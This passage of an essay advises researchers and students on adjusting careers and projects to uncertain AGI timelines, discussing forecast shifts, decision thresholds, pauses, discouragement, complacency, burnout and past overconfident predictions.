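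Ord told Wiblin that it is fine to plan for one AGI date, but a mistake to treat that date as certain and let everyone else bet on it too. People can ask colleagues which dates they are preparing for, then choose a neglected one that suits them.

The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale in ordinary disciplines. If every group in the chemist's department dropped its long projects after one alarming forecast, the department would have little to show if AGI arrived late. It would do better to let the groups with the right equipment continue their ageing tests while others take on quick projects.

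### When forecasts move

People who change their plans whenever a forecast changes may repeatedly reverse their decisions. Metaculus's median for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. During the same period, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for an Automated Coder much earlier, as the AI Futures Project reported in April and Lifland and colleagues reported in August.

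| Forecaster | Median in early 2026 | Median in April | Median in August | 80% interval in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

The August figures assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The two sources forecast different thresholds, so their opposite movements don't necessarily contradict each other. A date can also move later while the expected wait gets shorter. If a median moves from January 2029 to July 2029 over a year, the wait has shrunk by six months. A researcher should therefore compare the time remaining, because her plans depend on it.

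She should also ask why a forecast moved. The April changes came partly from new measurements by METR and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take people three years. He cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In November, METR's report on Anthropic influenced Lifland and colleagues more than anything else did. If she shortens her timeline after reading METR's report, and then shortens it again because these forecasters shortened theirs, she counts much of the same evidence twice.

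If she uses a weighted average, a change in one source should move the average only in proportion to that source's weight. Suppose she gives her short view 30% weight, and the forecasters behind it raise their estimated chance of AGI within three years from 40% to 60%. Her own estimate then rises by 6 percentage points, from about 18% to 24%.

Forecasts can also be wrong in the same direction for a long time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated progress, AI experts underestimated it by less, and only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it. Todd, who had also underestimated progress, found that when those leaders said something would happen in six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked fairly well.

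If a researcher expects to shorten her timeline again next year, she should shorten it now, because her current forecast should already reflect any change she can predict. But 18 months is a short record, and the Metaculus median moved the other way. It is reasonable to give some extra weight to forecasters who did well in Todd's comparison, but not to assume that every future surprise will shorten timelines.

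She can't expect to settle the matter by waiting a year either. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether data from 2026 would make its forecast for automated coding more certain. The project answered that its uncertainty should fall on average but could easily rise. If progress looks slower than expected, the probability spreads over more distant years, and the forecasters may become less confident about the date.

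### When to change course

The student can use his table to work out how far his forecast would have to move before his decision changed. He starts from the short view, with a 40% chance of AGI within three years. If he keeps the middle period at 35% and changes only the early and late chances, the research post remains his best plan as long as the early chance is between 30% and about 59%. Below that range the PhD is best, and above it the testing job is. A month of study that moves the early chance from 40% to 45% would improve his forecast but would not change his decision.

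Knowing the exact date would be worth much more, because he could then choose the best plan for it and raise his expected good from 7.9 to about 12.4. But no amount of reading will give him that date. He would probably gain more from checking the other figures in his table, for example by asking former students of his likely PhD supervisor how often they met with the supervisor and what they did afterwards.

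Changing plans takes time, and making up for that time takes longer than people expect. Suppose the chemist's present project produces 10 units of value a year and she has three years left to work on it, for a total of 30. A new project would produce 12 units a year but take six months to set up, so it would also total 30, and she would gain nothing by switching even though the new project is 20% better. If she had only one year left, the new project would have to be twice as good just to match the present one. A forecast of early AGI may tempt her to switch, but it also implies that she has less time to make up for the setup.

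Some changes are easier to reverse than others. Lawsen noted that it is easier to leave a PhD than to enter one, which favours starting if someone is undecided. But a student who learns that AGI is close may have little time to act on it, whereas one who learns that it is far away will still have time to adjust. This favours preparing for an early arrival first. These considerations conflict, so neither justifies a general rule, and it helps to find out what a particular change would involve. A student might ask whether the university would hold a place for a year, and a laboratory head whether a grant can pay for a different experiment.

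For most plans that take years, a review every six months is enough. People planning for AGI to arrive early should review theirs more often, and anyone should review their plan at once after a large surprise. In August, even the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' model distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. They interpret METR's report as showing that AI is now speeding up progress by at least that much. Someone whose next review was due in February would have been right to bring it forward.

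Choosing in advance what will trigger a review helps people avoid reacting to every headline. The chemist might review her plan when AI designs and completes a study like hers with no more help than a technician provides, or when a battery company stops hiring chemists. The student might review his if his estimate of the chance of early AGI falls below 30% or rises above 59%. Between reviews, they can save forecasts in a file and keep working.

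### A slowdown of one or two years

Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A slowdown that delayed AGI by a fixed time would shift the dates in the same way as a diffusion lag. On the short view, the chance of finishing a five-year PhD before AGI arrives would rise from 45% to 53% with a one-year delay and 60% with a two-year delay. On the broad view, it would rise from 80% to 85% with a one-year delay and 90% with a two-year delay. On the slow view, it is already 93% without a delay.

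The delay matters most on the short view, but it may still not change the student's plan. If he knew the delay would last one year, the research post would still score higher than the PhD, by 8.0 to 7.5. If he knew it would last two years, the PhD would score higher, by 8.8 to 8.2. But he can't know this in advance, and if the only possibilities were a two-year delay and no delay, he would have to think the delay about 74% likely before the PhD became the better choice.

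A two-year pause might not delay AGI by two years, though. Ord warned Wiblin that AI companies could accumulate computing power during a ban and race ahead when it ended. He also thought a long ban might discourage investment and become easier to maintain over time. He prefers a moratorium, which would last until society found a compelling case for lifting it, to a "pause", a word that implies development will resume automatically. For planning, a pause with a fixed end moves the dates back by roughly its length, but a moratorium could move much of the probability into the "later or never" column.

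The PhD does best in that column, so a lasting moratorium would affect the student's decision more than a two-year pause. He should add an enforceable agreement of either kind to his list of triggers. A proposal or a speech in favour of one might raise his estimate by a few percentage points, which isn't enough to make him leave the research post.

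## Discouragement and complacency

A student finishing a PhD wrote to the mathematician David Bessis to ask how to cope with claims that AGI is one to three years away and will do all intellectual work. Many people seemed to be doing great research, the student added, "but is it all for naught?" A well-chosen plan doesn't remove this kind of discouragement, because someone can know that a project keeps most of its value and still find it hard to start work.

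Bessis, in *Letter to a PhD student*, thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, but he calls this the easy answer. In his view, an incomplete form of superhuman AI already exists and is ruining the usual ways of building a research career. He expects AI to take over scanning the literature, spotting hidden connections and applying known techniques. He thinks this will be enough to produce original research but not great research, because people will still have to decide why a question is worth studying and whether they are happy with the result.

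Bessis's advice depends on career stage. He thinks PhD students should finish their degrees, even if their reasons are selfish, such as learning interesting things and preferring research to other jobs. Looking for a postdoc afterwards may or may not make sense. Technical skills are worth learning even if students won't use them for thirty years, because learning them changes how they think. Bessis compares this to art students studying the old masters. About once a year, researchers should ask how the available tools have changed and whether their work matters to anyone outside their own circle. They can also ask whether they would still do it if they didn't need the money and had no social insecurities. If the research excites them and they have good conditions for it, Bessis sees no reason to give up, because doing what they care about is the best way to minimise regret.

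The student asked what to do if the forecast is right, but much of Bessis's answer assumes that it is wrong. He concedes that machines might one day match people in every way, including their experience of being alive, but dismisses this as irrelevant to the student's career because he thinks current technology isn't heading there. But AGI could also choose problems and judge the results, the work he reserves for people. If it arrived in two years, his advice about enjoyment and regret would still hold, but his reasons for thinking that the student's later research will matter would not.

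One reader replied that the letter "counterintuitively made me more anxious", without explaining why. Perhaps it was because Bessis turned a worry about dates into a harder question, whether most academic research was worth much before AI. Another reader quoted Ecclesiastes, which says that a farmer who keeps watching the wind never sows, and advises sowing in the morning and evening because nobody knows which seed will grow. This reply is more useful to someone with the short view, since it doesn't require doubting the forecast.

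### What discouragement costs

The calculations justify some discouragement. On the short view, a ten-year project with no carry-over value keeps only a quarter of its worth, and a researcher discouraged by this should probably work on something else. The same goes for a researcher discouraged about a large standard analysis that AI is about to make trivial.

Most routine work loses far less. Even on the short view, a paper that pays off in a year loses only a tenth of its expected value, assuming AGI would make it worthless. If the forecasts discourage the chemist so much that she works at 70% of her normal output for that year, she loses 30% of the year's work.

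| Share of the year's normal value | Short view | Broad view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal output, allowing for AGI | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 70% of normal output, if AGI were impossible | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% of normal output, allowing for AGI | 63% | 68% | 69% |

Her discouragement reduces the value of her research three times as much as the risk of early AGI does on the short view, and ten times as much on the broad view. On the broad view, that risk removes 3% of the value, equivalent to about eleven days of the year, so she would lose more by spending two weeks of working time reading alarming posts about timelines. The 70% figure is invented, and a smaller drop would do less damage, but on the broad view any drop of more than 3% is a greater loss than the one from AGI.

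On the short-timeline view, a five-year project loses 55% of its value if none of it carries over, which is more than the 30% a researcher loses by working badly. That is a good reason to consider a project whose benefits arrive sooner, but keeping the slow project and working on it half-heartedly would combine both losses.

A career can also lose much more value than the paper someone is writing this year. A postdoc might hope for a permanent academic post in ten years. On the short view, there is a 75% chance that AGI will arrive first, and it might leave few such posts. He would be right to feel discouraged about the post even though his current paper keeps 90% of its value. If he has been working evenings only to improve his chances at the post, he could reasonably work fewer of them.

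### What the surveys found

Early-career mathematicians are a useful group to ask, because AI is already solving problems they work on. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and neighbouring fields, from nearly 60 institutions, between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

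That is a striking share, but the question asked only about the direction of the change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. The survey spread through departmental email lists, group chats and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. Nearly all the answers came before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October.

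The written comments include both kinds of discouragement. One respondent had been put off at least two projects by the thought of spending two months on a well-known conjecture, only for AI to solve it in one attempt. This is reasonable, since precisely stated public problems are among the work most exposed to AI. Another found it hard to do research or go to seminars because no individual's work seemed likely to matter much in future. That feeling applies equally to every project, so it can't help anyone choose between them. A third was fairly relaxed about AI because they had only ever wanted to know the answers.

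Older and more established mathematicians may feel differently. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports interviews with more than 20 people in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future. But the interviews took place before September, when OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

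Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, says that the people he talks to worry less about losing their jobs than about how AI will change the experience of doing mathematics. It is hard to make yourself struggle with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds. This kind of discouragement doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. It could get worse even for a mathematician who becomes certain that AGI is thirty years away, and calculating how much to discount the value of research won't relieve it.

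Students in many subjects are reconsidering what to study. In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 American students recruited from an opt-in online panel. According to Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 42% of those taking a bachelor's degree had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI, and 13% had changed it. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that students in vocational fields (71%) and technology (70%) were the most likely to have considered this, but 54% of humanities students had too. These students were responding mainly to the job market, so the figures are weak evidence of whether they had become less willing to work.

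Two Chinese surveys measured motivation directly and seem to disagree. *The relationship between AI anxiety and academic motivation among university students* (Zhang, Shi and Lu, 2026) surveyed 1,484 students in September 2025. Those who were more anxious about AI were slightly less motivated to study (a correlation of −0.175), but anxiety accounted for only about 3% of the differences in motivation. Motivation was much more closely linked to how much students used strategies for managing their emotions (a correlation of 0.457). *AI anxiety and AI learning intention among Chinese university students* (Wu and He, 2026) surveyed 350 undergraduates and found that anxious students were more motivated to improve their AI skills.

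Both results could easily be true, since a frightened student might neglect her chemistry course and sign up for one on AI. Neither survey can show that anxiety caused anything, because each questioned people only once, and students who were already struggling may find AI more frightening.

Most studies of computing students are small. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 28 people and found that their stress about their careers averaged 4.54 out of 7. Of the 28, 23 gave a score of 4 or more, but 12 of those gave exactly 4, the midpoint of the scale. In *Perceived Importance of Cognitive Skills Among Computing Students* (2026), undergraduates expected all 11 skills they rated, including problem solving and critical thinking, to matter less as AI use increased. If students act on that belief, they could stop practising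 the judgement they need to check AI's work.

*Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) is more encouraging. Nearly all the engineering students in this study of introductory programming wanted to learn through effort, though they were also tempted to let AI do their assignments. Some coped by setting explicit limits on when they would use it, or by reminding themselves that they were there to learn. The chemist could use the first method by reserving certain mornings for thinking without AI.

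These studies are weak evidence on the question Bessis's correspondent asked, because they measured worry about jobs, courses or today's AI tools, and none compared people who expect AGI in two years with people who expect it in twenty. A good test would be to show some researchers, chosen at random, a carefully argued forecast of early AGI and then track their work for several months. Nobody seems to have done this, so the size of the effect is unknown and may vary greatly between people.

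### Four kinds of complacency

Complacent researchers can also appeal to forecasts, arguing that AI will soon solve a problem and so there is no need to work on it now. This is sometimes right for a large computational project. It fails as a general excuse because nobody knows when the AI will come, and even on short timelines, a two-year project started today brings its result forward by about three and a half years on average. The argument is weaker still in AI safety, since the system expected to solve the problem may be the one that people can't yet trust.

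A student interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) described classmates who reason this way about their own education. They let AI do their coursework because they will have AI in future anyway. But they will also need to recognise its mistakes, and they are skipping the exercises that would teach them how.

Other people assume that AGI is too far off to think about. Ord's essay for Forethought draws on Helen Toner's observation that even "long" timelines have become very short. Before ChatGPT, 10 to 20 years counted as a short timeline for AGI. Many staunch sceptics now expect human-level AI within that period. Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus also fell from about 50 years away to about 5. Forecasts can lengthen again, and someone who has thought carefully and still expects AGI to take a long time may be right to change nothing this year, because most of their projects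 would lose only a few per cent of their value. They become complacent if they never check which projects would lose much more, or if they don't know what evidence would change their mind.

When the date of AGI is deeply uncertain, a researcher has a more sophisticated excuse available: she can plan for whichever credible date is most convenient. This is easiest to catch by comparing several decisions. She might say that AGI is imminent when asked to clean a tedious dataset, but that nobody can predict its arrival when asked about her favourite ten-year project. Using the same written timeline for both decisions prevents this.

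The last excuse, which sounds like despair, is that if AGI is coming in three years, nothing one person does can matter in the time left, so they may as well stop trying. Another student's remark in *Stuck in a Spiral* suggests that this belief can be convenient. The student thought that some people say they will never get a job because it excuses them from doing any work.

Three years is enough time for several short projects, and even on the short view there is a 60% chance that AGI will take longer. For work on AI safety, the argument from neglectedness implies that earlier expected dates make research more valuable.

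Ord anticipates that readers might relax after hearing his case for broad timelines, so he cautions that "none of this implies we can slack off". He writes that people are in a race against AI without knowing whether it is a sprint or a marathon, and that time is short either way.

### The permanent sprint

People who don't know when AGI will arrive shouldn't work at a pace they can't sustain. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), Anna Salamon argues that the right sacrifices depend on how long the emergency will last. She was responding to people who had put parts of their lives on hold because they considered AI an emergency. Someone with five hours to solve a problem might skip a night's sleep, but someone with a year will usually get more done by sleeping normally.

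Whether personal sacrifices make sense also depends on whether people know what to do. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage can sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because she knows the money will solve the problem. Salamon thought nobody had a plan that clear for AI. People who gave up sleep, friendships and wide reading were therefore trading things that help in almost any situation for work that might prove useless. Her advice rested more on the lack of a clear plan than on any forecast, as she wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period was two years away or more than thirty.

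Salamon had seen people exhaust themselves in machine-learning internships she doubted were worth it, and several had told her that effective altruism or AI safety had left them unable to have serious hobbies. These are her impressions of people she knew, and nobody has counted how common this is. She also wants people to keep pursuing relationships and children, which she admits is probably her hardest opinion to justify.

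Four years later, some people in AI safety do have a specific plan to get AI companies to slow down within 6 to 12 months. By Salamon's reasoning, a shorter emergency and a clearer plan justify giving up more than in 2022, so these people might postpone a holiday or a side project. But 12 months is still long enough for the effects of lost sleep to build up.

As a rough calculation, suppose the safety researcher does 20% more work than usual next year, then burns out and does only half her usual work the year after. For simplicity, assume that AGI arrives either at the end of the first year or after the end of the second. If it arrives at the end of the first year, she gains 0.2 of a year's work. If not, she loses a net 0.3. The sprint increases her expected work before AGI only if the chance of arrival by the end of the first year is above 60%, and even on the short view, that chance is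 just 10%.

On the short view, the calculation favours sprinting only if next year's work counts for at least 2.25 times as much as the following year's. People who think the outcome depends on the next few months may believe it does. Levin's leverage factor of 3 doesn't support them, because he applies it to the whole period before 2029, which includes both years. The calculation also assumes that longer hours produce more work all year, which may be too optimistic for research that depends on noticing things.

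A reader of Salamon's post realised they found emergencies attractive because in an emergency every move is forced and there are no awkward trade-offs. Someone who feels relieved when a forecast gets worse may be feeling the same attraction.

A permanent sprint also rules out every long project, because something else will always do more good in the next three years. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close. He finished it in time, and meets people working on major risks who say it inspired them to start. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to effective charities, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. Ord would have started neither project if he had planned every year as though AGI were about to arrive. He is unusually successful, though, and many long projects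 fail regardless of when AGI arrives.

The sense of emergency can also put pressure on people with other expertise. One critic of AI safety recruitment had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pushed into AI work regardless of their skills, experience or interests. The critic asked why someone who had spent a decade feeding the homeless should change fields. A defender replied that two doctors with backgrounds in public health now do exceptional work on AI risk. Another warned that talented people often stay away because they wrongly doubt their ability.

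Each is describing real people, and a general appeal can't be aimed at only one group. A public-health doctor needs to ask what she would do in AI safety next year, how long it would take her to become good at it, and who would take over her present work. If an appeal to switch makes her feel guilty but she can't answer these questions, she should find out more before she resigns. Outside AI safety, researchers more often feel pressure to produce. Several respondents to Brandenberger and colleagues felt they had to use AI more than they wanted to, and publish faster, to keep up with others who did.

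### What confident dates have cost

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Bessis points out that ten years later the United States has a major shortage of radiologists, and argues that Hinton mistook spotting tumours on X-rays for the whole job.

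Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been bad even if his forecast about reading images had been nearly right, because it left no room for error. If hospitals had followed the advice and the forecast was too early, patients would have gone without radiologists, and training new ones takes years. Ignoring a correct forecast would have meant that some doctors had to retrain. A cautious hospital could have kept its training places and reviewed the number every year. Hinton's mistake is not evidence that AGI is far away, though, and Todd found that most people underestimated recent AI progress.

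Tarifi is equally confident in warning that people who start a PhD are throwing away years of their lives. According to Fore, he reasons that AI itself "is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD", and that even its application to robotics will be solved by then. Tarifi, who earned his own PhD in AI in 2012, suggests a niche such as AI for biology, or perhaps no degree at all. He first said this in 2025, and a five-year degree begun then would end in 2030, so it is too early to tell whether he was right.

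The same article reports that Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, had a student drop out to accept a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. Hoffmann saw no reason to keep students who can already get the job they want. The offer was a better reason to give up a degree than Tarifi's predicted date, because the job already existed.

People made this mistake long before AI. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger thezvi recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live that long. He thinks this may not have been so crazy, given how close nuclear war came. Still, those who survived needed the money. He adds that religious groups who expected Judgment Day on a particular date often made poor decisions, even by the standards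 of their beliefs.

Some preparation for an early date still makes sense, even though these stories can make it look foolish. Cotton-Barratt explained in 2015 why such preparation will usually look silly afterwards. If AGI really has a 1% chance of arriving soon, then in most of the 99 cases out of 100 where it doesn't, people will look back with a better understanding of AI and conclude that the chance was effectively zero.

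The probabilities are higher now, but the problem remains. If the broad view is right, a researcher who prepares for AGI within three years has a 90% chance of seeing the date pass without it, in which case colleagues who ignored the possibility will appear wise. She can protect herself by writing down in advance how likely she thinks an early arrival is and why she is preparing anyway. In 2029 she can ask whether 10% was a sensible estimate, not just whether AGI came. It also helps to tell other people the probability, because she will have nothing to retract if AGI doesn't come, as she would if she had announced that it would arrive in 2028.

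### Telling a judgement from a mood

A researcher who feels that her work has become pointless can check whether an AGI forecast explains the feeling by comparing how she feels about different projects. An early AGI date should reduce the value of some projects, such as a five-year study or a standard analysis, far more than others. If she feels equally hopeless about all of them, the forecast probably isn't the reason.

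She should also be able to name what changed. For example, she might have raised her estimate of the chance of AGI within three years from 18% to 24% after reading METR's report, or AI might have just completed an analysis she thought was years away. She can then recalculate with the new figure and see whether her decision changes. If she can't say which figure changed, or if it has hardly changed since she last felt fine about her work, she has no new reason to abandon it.

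Her response to good news is another clue. Someone who shortens her timeline after one alarming headline should be equally willing to lengthen it after a reassuring result of the same quality. She should wait a week before acting on either, unless a real deadline prevents it. A judgement should still hold after a week, and she can use the time to explain it to a colleague who has no stake in her decision.

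A changed judgement usually gives the chemist something else to do. She might start the ageing tests early, drop the software or ring a manufacturer who could use her results. A mood more often leads her to stop working, or to work frantically on whatever is nearest. Salamon suggests looking at what happens to the rest of a person's life. People who have had a genuine wake-up call tend to look after their health, study new things and face conflicts they had been avoiding. People borrowing from the future rely on stimulants, and have no time for exercise or textbooks and little energy for anything new.

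Complacency can also be a mood, and the same checks apply. If the chemist feels comfortable about every project, including one that AI could finish next month, she probably hasn't done the calculations. If she has slept badly for weeks and no longer enjoys anything, at work or outside it, she should see a doctor before deciding anything about her research.
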